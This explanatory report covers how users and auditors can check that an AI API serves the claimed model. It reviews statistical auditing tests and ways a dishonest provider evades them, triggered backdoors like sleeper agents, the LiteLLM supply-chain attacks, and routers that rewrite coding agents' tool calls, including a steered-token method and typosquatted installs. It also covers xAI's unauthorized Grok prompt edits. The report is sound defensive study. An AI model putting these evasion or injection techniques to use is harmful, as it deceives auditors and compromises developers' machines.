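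The test puts two answers to the same prompt side by side and counts the positions where they have the same token (a word or part of a word). It does this for pairs of endpoint answers, pairs of reference answers, and mixed pairs, and then computes

average within the endpoint + average within the reference − 2 × average across the two.

If both sets come from the same model, pairs with one answer from each set agree about as often as pairs from within a single set, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a larger result could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets give a result at least as large.

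In simulations, the test caught a median of 77.4% of altered models, such as compressed or watermarked ones, but it was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial Llama endpoints in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

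This is the second test Zhang and colleagues applied to the resellers, with the developers' APIs as the reference. It found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. In their controlled trial, it missed 18.67% of substitutes, far more than LLMmap did.

### Ranking one answer among many

A provider can notice when someone asks the same question ten times, because this is unusual. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, and the prompts can be ordinary requests. On their own computer, the auditor has the genuine model answer each prompt many times.

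The auditor scores each answer by how unlikely its wording is under the genuine model. At each position, the model ranks all possible next tokens by probability, so the most likely token has rank 1 and the fortieth most likely has rank 40. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. The auditor then calculates the fraction of local answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer. If 37 of 100 do, the result is 0.37.

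If the endpoint runs the same model, this position is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so with 200 prompts about 20 answers should fall in each tenth of the range. A different model tends to push the answers towards one end. A standard statistical test, Cramér–von Mises, measures how uneven the positions are, and the auditor reports a difference when an endpoint running the same model would produce positions this uneven less than 5% of the time.

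Zhu and colleagues tested the method on compressed models, fine-tuned models, hidden system prompts that weaken a model's refusals, and replacement with a different model. They report that it outperformed the two-sample test in every setting with the same number of requests. But it requires the model's weights, so it works only for open models, and they had not tested it against a provider who knows the method.

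### Allowing for honest differences

Both tests check whether the endpoint behaves exactly like the reference, but an endpoint serving the right weights often doesn't. The provider may choose another temperature (the setting for how random the wording is), penalise repeated words or add a system prompt. If the auditor's reference doesn't use the same settings, the test may flag an honest provider.

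*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, assumes that legitimate settings such as temperature shift all the answers together, whereas a provider who sends some requests to another model adds a few answers that stand out. It scores how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model, adjusts the assumed temperature until the average score is about zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3.

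Here is a simplified example. Suppose an answer has 30 words, and for each word the claimed model gives its favourite a probability of 90% and a single alternative 10%. An honest answer then contains three alternatives on average, with a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 1.64. An answer with k alternatives has the score

z = (k − 3) / 1.64.

An answer with four alternatives scores 0.6, which is unremarkable. One with eight scores 3.04 and counts as atypical.

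Suppose an honest provider runs the model at a higher temperature, so that the alternative appears 20% of the time. Its answers contain six alternatives on average, and about 24% of them have eight or more, so a batch of 200 would include about 48 atypical answers even though the provider is honest. Adjusting for temperature sets the expected number to six and the standard deviation to √(30 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 2.19. An answer then needs 13 alternatives to score above 3, and on average fewer than one honest answer in 200 has that many.

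If the provider sends 20 of the 200 requests to another model, some of those 20 answers will still be atypical. In one of the study's settings, the method flags an endpoint when it finds eight atypical answers. A substitute from another model family words its answers quite differently and will often give eight or more. With an earlier release of the same model, perhaps only 30% of the substituted answers will be atypical, or six on average, so the endpoint will usually pass.

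The limit of eight comes from running the genuine model locally under 16 to 19 settings that an honest provider might plausibly use and counting the atypical answers each produces. The choice of settings strongly affects how often the test wrongly flags an honest provider. The developer of Qwen, one of the two model families in the study, applies a penalty for repetition on its own endpoint. The test wrongly flagged that endpoint in 26.9% of audits when the list of settings left out penalties, and in 3.5% when it included them.

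| | Two-sample test (2024) | Rank-based test (2025) | *API-TAIL* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to the endpoint | about 10 for each of 20 to 25 prompts | one per prompt | 200, one per prompt |
| What the auditor needs | answers from a trusted source | the weights, and many local answers per prompt | the weights, to score each answer |
| API charge | under $1 | depends on the number of prompts | under $0.16 |
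| False alarms | 5% by design in simulations, 4.67% in the resale study's trial | 5% by design | at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints |
| Detection | median 77.4% when the altered model gives every answer | higher than the two-sample test in its developers' experiments | at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings when a substitute gives 10% of answers |

The detection figures are not comparable, because a substitute model that gives every answer is much easier to catch than one that gives a tenth of them. *API-TAIL* does include a direct comparison, in which neither older test detected any of the endpoints that used a substitute for 10% of answers. The researchers had first adjusted the older tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings, which forced those tests to ignore small differences. This is a fair method, but the researchers adapted the older tests themselves, and nobody else appears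 to have repeated the comparison yet.

Even the newest test can miss a substitute more than 90% of the time, depending on how the substitute is served. The hardest one to catch was Qwen3.6-27B, the release before the advertised Qwen3.8-27B. In audits with long answers, when one provider served it for 10% of requests, the test caught the substitution in 69% of audits with 200 requests and 93% with 400. When the substitute came from the developer's own platform, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them swapped.

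The test's results also depend on which settings it counts as the same model. Its list of honest settings includes compressed weights, so endpoints running at about 4 bits nearly always passed on short answers, although the rank-based test was built partly to catch them. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% to 99% of audits.

### How a dishonest provider can pass

Honest variation makes the tests less sensitive, and a dishonest provider can exploit this. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* examines several ways of doing so.

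A provider can swap the model for only some requests. When 20% of answers came from the substitute, the two-sample test did no better than chance. When the substitute was a compressed version of the same model, programs trained to recognise a model's writing style were right about half the time, which is also no better than chance.

A provider can also recognise the test and answer it with the real model. Benchmark questions are public, so the provider can check incoming prompts against a list of them. Even without a list, a provider that caches recent prompts to save work will notice the repeated prompts of the two-sample test. LLMmap's fixed prompts are also recognisable, and Jiahao Zhang, Xiuyu Li and Suhang Wang showed in 2026 that services can fake fingerprints, as *API-TAIL* notes. Several public websites now offer to test an endpoint, and some sellers display badges saying their models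 have passed verification, but a badge is weak evidence if the seller can identify the website's requests.

A provider can also ignore the temperature the user asks for, or withhold log probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each word was. Log probabilities make a comparison much more precise, but auditors often can't get them, so the newer tests do without them.

The last two tests are harder to recognise because they use one natural request per prompt. But a provider could evade them without recognising them if it chose carefully which requests to swap. In *API-TAIL*'s simulated audits, the provider picked requests at random. A provider that sent only easy questions to the cheaper model would probably produce fewer answers that stand out, because the two models are more likely to answer those questions the same way. It could also target particular customers, as the Notepad++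 attackers did, and then tests from any other account would find nothing.

Resellers can change suppliers without notice, so Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to mix a few test prompts into their work every day or every few thousand requests, and to keep the raw answers so someone can examine them later.

### Misbehaviour on rare prompts

A provider who swaps models to save money has to do it on many requests, because each swap saves little. That makes the swapping easier for tests to detect. Someone who tampers with a model to cause harm may need only one answer, which the same tests could miss.

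Suppose an altered model, like Anthropic's sleeper agents, writes insecure code only when the prompt contains a trigger, in this case a certain company's name. If the name appears in one request in 100,000, an audit of 200 ordinary requests has about a 0.2% chance of including it. Even if the audit did include it, one strange answer would be far fewer than the eight that the example's test requires.

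Fine-tuning a model might also change its output on unrelated prompts, which could expose a careless attacker. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on programming examples and, after only 42 training steps, detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia text. But the tests are public, so an attacker can run them too and keep adjusting the model until it passes. A narrow edit like PoisonGPT's would probably be harder to detect even without such adjustments.

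An attacker who controls the endpoint can avoid the problem altogether by keeping the genuine model and using the altered one only for chosen prompts. Zhu and colleagues describe such an endpoint with the formula

served answers = (1 − q(x)) × genuine model + q(x) × altered model,

where q(x) is the chance that prompt x goes to the altered model. If q(x) is zero for every prompt the auditor sends, all the answers come from the genuine model. No test of those answers, however many there are, can then flag the endpoint more often than it would flag an honest one, and even a check on the genuine weights would succeed unless it also covered the second model and the program that chooses between them.

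## API routers: software between the user and the model

An API router can also send chosen prompts to a different model, without running any model itself. Companies use routers to give all their software access to several providers through one address and one key, and to send requests to a second provider when the first fails. LiteLLM is open-source router software that a company can run on its own servers, while OpenRouter is a hosted service. Many resellers of model access run routers too.

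### What happens to a request

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a router handles a request. The user's program opens an encrypted connection to the router and sends the prompt with a key that the router's operator issued. The router decrypts the request, checks the key, and picks a provider and one of the operator's accounts there. It then opens a second encrypted connection to the provider, forwards the prompt with that account's key, passes the answer back as it arrives and counts the tokens for billing.

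The prompt and the answer are plain text inside the router, between the two connections. Whoever controls the router can therefore copy, reroute or rewrite them, including any files and passwords that the user's program sent along.

The user can't tell from an answer whether the router has altered it, because providers don't sign their answers. Detecting a change would require comparing the text the user received with the provider's record of what its model wrote, if the provider kept one. The user has no account with the provider through which to ask for that record, because the request was sent under the router operator's account.

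A request may also pass through more than one router. In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Crosley (2026) repeats the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller buys from a larger aggregator, which uses OpenRouter, which forwards the request to the company that runs the model. The developer chose only the reseller and can't see the others, but each of them can read and change the text.

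### LiteLLM, March 2026

Programmers usually install LiteLLM from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site for sharing Python code. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two altered versions to PyPI, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* attributes the attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a program that scans software for known security flaws. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that on 19 March they moved the version tags of Trivy's GitHub component to a malicious release that collected credentials. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's build system fetched the latest Trivy without specifying a version or checking a checksum. This exposed the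 token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. As at Codecov, the attackers stole credentials through a tool that customers ran during their builds.

With the token, the attackers could upload directly to PyPI and bypass LiteLLM's release process. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) notes that neither version had a matching release on GitHub. LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because it used fixed versions of its components. The source code on GitHub was clean, so anyone who compared it with the PyPI files could have found the added code. LiteLLM later made this comparison for earlier releases 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and published their SHA-256 checksums.

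The malicious code searched the computer for SSH keys (which give access to other machines), cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the code encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that did not belong to the company. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) also lists command histories and cryptocurrency wallets among the targets. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the code also tried to spread through clusters of servers and installed a backdoor that regularly checked for more programs to run.

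### An accidental crash

In version 1.82.7 the code ran only when a program loaded the part of LiteLLM that contained it. Version 1.82.8, which the attackers uploaded 13 minutes later, added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the code ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

This second method exposed the attack because the malicious code started a new Python process, which read the same file and started another, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. This happened to Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch, who traced the crash to LiteLLM and published his findings. Version 1.82.7 did not have this fault, so the attack might have lasted much longer if the attackers had stopped at that version.

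The attackers also tried to suppress the warning. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recorded at 13:03 UTC that the project owner's account had closed the public GitHub discussion as "not planned" and that hundreds of bots were spamming it. But 13 readers still reported the package to PyPI, which the attackers did not control.

Reports differ on how long the altered versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but that can't be right, because the period would have ended at 11:19, before the altered versions were discovered. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) dates the discovery to 11:48 and the quarantine, when PyPI blocked further downloads, to 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the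 upload, and the quarantine began after 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably the best, since PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine. Despite its 40-minute estimate, LiteLLM cautiously asked anyone who had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their system.

In that time users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, and PyPI used this rate to estimate that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. Many of the downloads were probably automatic builds, so the number of organisations involved is much smaller. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of the stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains.

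### What the same access would have allowed

The altered LiteLLM stole credentials. Nobody has reported that it swapped models or changed any answers.

The malicious code in both versions was in proxy_server.py, which handles requests when LiteLLM runs as a router. Code in that file could have copied every prompt, sent one chosen company's prompts to another model, or edited the answers. None of this would have exhausted a computer's memory, and the company's staff would have seen ordinary-looking answers from a router on their own server. They could have found the change by comparing the installed package with the source code.

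PyPI advises users to record the checksum of every package they rely on and to set their installer to ignore packages less than, for example, three days old. Either measure would have kept the March versions off machines that were already running LiteLLM. The waiting period also delays security fixes, so PyPI recommends a separate way of getting those quickly.

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March and started signing its Docker images. But LiteLLM (2026) reports that on 21 October its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports that in May the company accidentally published a master key to one of its internal systems and then failed to revoke it. The attacker used the key to obtain GitHub tokens belonging to LiteLLM's staff, then started the release with one engineer's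 token and approved it with another's.

This was an attack on the build, so the release would have passed a signature check, but two records showed that something was wrong. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* notes that the official source code for 1.107.0 on GitHub did not contain the malware. The build record for the Docker image also gave the source as Berri-AI/litellm, while the real repository is BerriAI/litellm. SLSA calls this kind of record provenance, and it helps only if software compares the name exactly, since a person could easily miss the hyphen. PyPI removed the version in less than two hours, but users had already downloaded it about 49,000 times.

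### When the answer is a command

A chatbot user reads an answer before acting on it. An agent is a program that lets a model act by itself. It sends the model a list of tools, such as running a command or editing a file. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs. The agent carries out the call and sends back the result. A coding agent repeats this many times in one task, on the developer's computer and with the developer's permissions.

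A router that rewrites one of these answers can therefore run a command on the user's machine. Suppose the model replies with the command `pip install requests`, which installs a popular Python package. The router changes it to `pip install reqeusts`, and the attacker has registered a package under that misspelled name. The tool call is still valid, so the agent installs the attacker's code. Agents can ask the user to confirm each step, but many developers turn this off because it slows the work.

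### Testing 428 routers

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, bought access to 28 paid routers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, the researchers ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment, executed every tool call that came back, and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They also let the routers see bait credentials for an Amazon cloud account and an Ethereum cryptocurrency wallet.

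| What the researchers observed | 28 paid routers | 400 free routers |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of the planted Amazon credentials | 0 | 17 |
| Led to theft from the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two conditional routers attacked only after the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the agent was working on a project in the programming languages Rust or Go and running without asking the user for confirmation. An auditor who sent ten test requests would have found nothing wrong with either.

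About 2% of the routers therefore put malicious code into answers, but this figure doesn't apply to routers in general. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the researchers left out routers that companies run for their own staff. They could also count only the attacks they triggered, and a router that copies passwords for later use leaves no trace in its answers. One bad router among the 28 paid ones is too few to show whether paying makes a difference.

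*What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) found no confirmed case of injected code in 1,686 answers from routers, which rules out a rate above 0.18% with 95% confidence for the requests sent. But the tests did not execute tools, include secrets or build up long conversations, any of which might trigger a conditional attack. The automatic detector also flagged 64 answers that turned out to be harmless, 16 of them from the official providers.

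The two results are compatible because *What the Middleman Delivers* measured answers, while Liu and colleagues counted routers. A router that attacks one kind of session can deliver thousands of clean answers in other sessions.

### Honest routers with bad suppliers

Liu and colleagues also tested how an honest router might expose its users. They deliberately leaked one of their OpenAI keys in groups that router operators use. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens, and the researchers could read the traffic because they owned the account. The traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

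The researchers then set up badly protected routers as decoys. Other people found them and sent about two billion tokens through them. Crosley reports that this traffic came from 440 Codex sessions on 398 projects or machines and contained 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions the agent was running commands without confirmation, so the researchers could have run any command on those machines by changing a single answer.

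The developers in these sessions had probably never heard of the decoys. They had chosen another router, whose operator or a supplier further along the chain had used the researchers' server. Such an operator may not know that anything is wrong with the answers it passes on.

### What coding agents do with an altered answer

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in July whether altered answers change what agents run. They recorded agents fixing three real bugs from open-source projects, then replayed the answers through a router that altered one of them. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, including commands that steal passwords and edits that introduce errors, and tried each on all three tasks, for 1,200 runs per configuration.

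The router altered the answer in one of four ways. It replaced the whole answer with the malicious call, added the call to the genuine answer, or added it and rewrote the model's explanation to match. The fourth method generated a new answer one token at a time, using the same model twice. One copy saw only the task, and the other also had an instruction to include the malicious call. The router chose each token with probability

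p = 0.75 × p(steered) + 0.25 × p(clean).

If the steered copy gives the next token of the malicious command an 80% chance and the clean copy gives it 4%, the router picks it 61% of the time. The resulting text is fluent, with no visible join between the genuine and added parts.

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the malicious calls, whichever method the router used. The result was the same whether the agents ran everything without confirmation or used more cautious settings. In planning mode, Claude Code is supposed to only read files, but this restriction is an instruction to the model, and the router added its call after the model had answered. Some agents ask a second model to review risky steps, but those requests went through the same router, which could have altered the review too.

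The work also looked normal. When Fu and colleagues tried four models behind Claude Code, the share of tasks it completed fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. A developer who checked only whether the bug was fixed would usually have had no reason to suspect the router.

The study used three tasks and ran each combination once. It did not test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves the steps. That person would have seen some of the malicious commands. In one run, while the agent was fixing a bug in SQLFluff, a tool for checking database queries, the router inserted a command to download a script and run it in the shell. An attentive developer might have stopped that command, but probably would not have stopped a plausible edit with a small error in it.

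### Lists, reviewers and signatures

Liu and colleagues tried an allowlist, a list of the web domains and packages that an agent may use, and it blocked all their malicious commands and 1% of harmless ones. Fu and colleagues' allowlist blocked only 31% to 44% of the malicious calls, mainly because the two groups tested different attacks. Liu and colleagues tested commands that downloaded something from a new address or installed an unknown package, which the list covers. A quarter of Fu and colleagues' calls wrote faulty code, which needs neither. Liu and colleagues also found that an attacker who knew about the list could get past it every time, for example by putting the malicious file on a permitted site.

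Fu and colleagues then had another model, reached directly through its official provider, review each call. This review blocked between 39% and 64% of the malicious calls, depending on the reviewing model and the method of attack. It did not examine edits to existing files, which made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls.

These checks test whether a command looks dangerous, but they can't show whether the model wrote it. To make that possible, Liu and colleagues propose that the provider sign each answer, with the signature covering the model's name, the tool call and a random number that the user's program sent with the request. The program would check the signature before running anything. If a router had changed the command, the check would fail, and the random number would stop the router from reusing an old signed answer. The researchers knew of no major provider that offered this.

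A signature would not keep the router from copying passwords, because the router reads the request before the provider does. Xie and colleagues would prevent this by using protected hardware to run the part of the router that handles the text, so that the operator can't see the text. Neither measure would help if the provider itself served a different model under the same name, since it would sign that model's answers too.

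## Grok and Claude, 2025: changes inside a developer's own service

A developer that serves its own model doesn't need a reseller or router, so its own staff are best placed to change the answers. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each explained publicly why users had received a different system from the one the company meant to run. Somebody at xAI had changed the system without permission, while Anthropic had made a series of engineering mistakes.

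### Grok's instructions, May 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to users on the social network X. On Wednesday 14 May 2025 it started raising the widely disputed claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, and Grok supplied them and then went on about attacks on white farmers.

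Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by posting a photo from a dog show and asking "is this true?" She got an answer about South Africa. She told the Associated Press (carried in Newsday, 2025) that somebody had evidently written the answer in, because a chatbot's wording normally varies and Grok kept making nearly identical points. She thought they had also made a mistake that caused the answer to appear far more often than they intended.

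xAI explained itself late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints the statement. At about 3:15 am Pacific time on Wednesday, somebody had altered the bot's system prompt so that it gave a specific response on a political topic, and had got around the company's code review to do it. xAI did not name the person, publish the altered text or explain how the change had passed the review.

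xAI mentioned only the prompt, and nothing suggests that anyone touched the weights. A checksum of the weights would have matched on that Wednesday, just as the ISOs on Linux Mint's mirrors did in 2016. But the system that users met was no longer the one xAI had reviewed, because the prompt helps to determine every answer.

People noticed the change quickly because it was clumsy and Grok's replies on X are public. Anyone could read the answers other users received, and journalists shared screenshots of them. In a private chat, each user would have seen one odd answer and might have ignored it. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, the replies would have looked like the model's ordinary opinion.

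A similar episode had occurred three months earlier. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that X users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that the company removed it once people pointed it out. He took this as a sign that the system was working, since xAI had let users read the prompt. That openness did expose the change, but xAI's controls had let one employee alter the live prompt, and in May somebody did so again.

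xAI promised three remedies in May. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that no employee could change a prompt without review, and have a team on duty around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed. The first remedy would give outsiders a reference copy to compare with, like the duplicated checksums at Linux Mint.

### A published prompt that the bot was not using

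The reference copy failed within two months. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account of an update, at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, to code that ran before the model. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and called itself MechaHitler. The update stayed active for 16 hours, until about 3 pm the next day, according to NDTV's *We Deeply Apologise*. xAI says it saw bad answers on the morning of 8 July.

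xAI removed lines from the instructions one after another to find the ones responsible. One of them told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, looked for that line in the history of the prompts that xAI had published and found that it had never been there. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the repository showed what somebody had uploaded while the bot ran on other text. A member of the public who checked it on 8 July would have missed the instruction that caused the trouble.

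Willison recommended that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deploys a prompt. This would keep staff from forgetting to update it, but an insider who could change the live prompt might also be able to stop the automatic updates. Users can also check by asking the bot for its prompt, though it may misquote the prompt or be instructed to withhold it. One user could not get Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version, to reveal its prompt. Willison at first thought this was a deliberate restriction, then added that it might be a display fault.

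xAI attributed the July episode to the update and said that it had nothing to do with the underlying model. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small change of prompt would not push other companies' models into racism. If he is right, the weights and the prompt were both partly responsible, and a review of the weights under one prompt can't establish how they will behave under another.

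Other developers give outsiders less to compare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists prompts in xAI's repository for Grok 4, Grok 3 and the bot on X, and finds none published by DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish its chat service's prompts, so either he did not count xAI's repository or it had lapsed.

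### Claude's misrouted requests, August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of processor and divides incoming requests among many groups of servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in this system.

| Fault | What users received | Began | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The router sent some requests to the wrong servers | Weaker answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September, reaching the last platform on 18 September |
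| Engineers misconfigured some servers | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| New code triggered a compiler error | Answers in which the likeliest next word sometimes dropped out, confirmed for Claude Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September |

The first fault comes closest to model substitution. At first it sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August a routine change in load balancing raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. The share was much lower for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% at Amazon and under 0.0004% at Google.

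The routing was also "sticky", so a wrong server that had answered a user usually got that user's follow-up messages too. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports conflicted. Someone trying to reproduce a complaint would probably have reached the right server, much as the Notepad++ volunteers would have received a genuine update.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed the first routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault appeared. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody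 at first connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

The early stage was hard to detect, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the right servers solve 90% of a set of test tasks and the wrong ones solve 70%. If 0.8% of requests reach the wrong servers, the overall success rate falls by 0.16 percentage points. Chance alone moves the measured rate by about √(0.9 × 0.1 / n) in a test of n tasks, and for the drop to be twice that size, the test needs about 140,000 tasks. If 16% of requests reach the wrong servers, the drop is 3.2 points and about 350 tasks are enough. A share 20 times smaller therefore takes 400 times as many tests. For downloaded files it takes only 20 times as many, because a single bad file proves tampering, while even the right servers give some wrong answers.

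Anthropic later reported the shares of requests that were misrouted to a fraction of a percent, so its records must have shown which servers handled which requests. Comparing those records with the intended routes would have been easier than judging answers, and could have exposed the fault in its first days. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of its live systems, but both still examine answers. Outsiders can't examine the routing records.

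A deliberate swap would probably last longer than the month in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's users complained because the answers got worse, and someone who wanted to go unnoticed would choose a substitute that answered as well as the original.

### Substitution as company policy

Developers also switch models on purpose. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system in ChatGPT that could move a single message on a sensitive or emotional topic to a different model. After users reacted strongly to the changed answers, Nick Turley, who heads ChatGPT, announced this in a statement that Willison reproduced. He said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

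OpenAI applied a similar policy to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated classifiers look for signs of hacking and send suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. OpenAI at first judged whole accounts but planned to judge most requests separately later. It admits that ordinary programming work sometimes triggers the switch. In *Ask HN* (2026), a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a paying customer described how the model suddenly became slower and felt different one afternoon. He turned on detailed logging and found that the responses were labelled as coming from GPT-5.2. OpenAI attached that label itself, so this check works only while the provider labels honestly.

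Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model quietly gave weaker answers when it detected requests about developing cutting-edge AI. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, compared with the roughly 0.8% that its router had misdirected the previous August. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the methods included changing the prompt, applying steering vectors (adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which can mean loading a small set of extra weights. A checksum of the main weights would have matched throughout.

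Users learned of the policy from a paragraph in the 319-page system card, Anthropic's published safety document on the model. After a day of protest, the company apologised and made the restriction visible. Requests of this kind now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. One user whose work on a mathematical paper triggered the switch said that the answers were good and that they would not have known of the switch without the notice.

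*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) suggests a reason for the secrecy. People who run automated searches for prompts that defeat a safeguard need to know whether each attempt worked, and a visible refusal tells them, while a slightly worse answer doesn't. But the essay also points out that users can't report a false alarm they never see, so the company loses complaints that would help it correct its classifier. The restriction could also expand without any outsider noticing. This second objection is stronger because it would apply even if the classifier were perfectly accurate.

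### From approved checkpoint to answer

Suppose a company tests checkpoint 0417 and approves it for sale as assistant-2. Several steps lie between that approval and the answer a user receives, and a change at any of them would give users something other than what the company approved.

If the approval record contains only the number 0417 and no checksum, a different file placed under that number will also appear approved. Engineers then convert the checkpoint for the processors that will run it, often lowering its precision and splitting it across many chips. Conversion changes the bytes, so the approved checksum no longer matches any file the servers use, and someone has to record a new checksum for each converted copy. A company that serves a model on three kinds of processor may need three.

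The converted files go into internal storage, and the servers load them into memory. If someone restores the right file after a server has loaded the wrong one, a later check of the storage will find nothing wrong. A table connects the name assistant-2 with checkpoint 0417. Changing that entry to 0422 moves every customer to another model, although every stored file is still genuine. Routing rules can also send a particular account to different servers. Such rules have ordinary uses, including trials of new models and OpenAI's treatment of flagged accounts, so an additional rule wouldn't stand out.

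| Step | Past incident of the same form | Who can usually make the change | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved checkpoint | LiteLLM, October 2026: an attacker approved a release with a second engineer's token | Research and release staff | Testers who kept their own checksum |
| Conversion | SolarWinds: intruders added code during the build | Engineers who prepare models for serving | Anyone who repeats the conversion and compares the results |
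| Internal storage | Codecov: the attacker overwrote the stored script | Storage administrators, and automated jobs with write keys | Whoever receives alerts about changed files |
| Loading | Diffusers: an attacker could change a file between the check and the download | Engineers who run the servers | Staff who compare the weights in memory with the approved ones |
| Table of model names | Linux Mint: intruders changed the download links | Release engineers and those on call for emergencies | Anyone who reads the table's history of changes |
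| Routing by account | Notepad++: attackers redirected selected users | Engineers who manage traffic | Staff who audit the rules, or the customer if the answers look wrong |

The exact division of these jobs varies by company, but in every row employees are the most likely to notice. Outsiders might use the two-sample test to detect a new entry in the table of names, but the test would also flag a legitimate update.

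### When insiders hold the keys

The attackers at Linux Mint and Codecov could not alter the outside copies of the checksums that exposed them. An insider may not face that limit. If one administrator could replace the stored weights, sign the new list of checksums with the release key and delete log entries, a colleague who checked would find a valid signature and a log that looked complete. Signatures and logs protect against insiders only if different people control them.

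It isn't known how many people at the large AI companies have such access. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that, according to former staff, anyone who could open OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. This describes who could read the code and doesn't show who could change what the company serves. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in protection against both insiders and outside attackers, and one source said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026.

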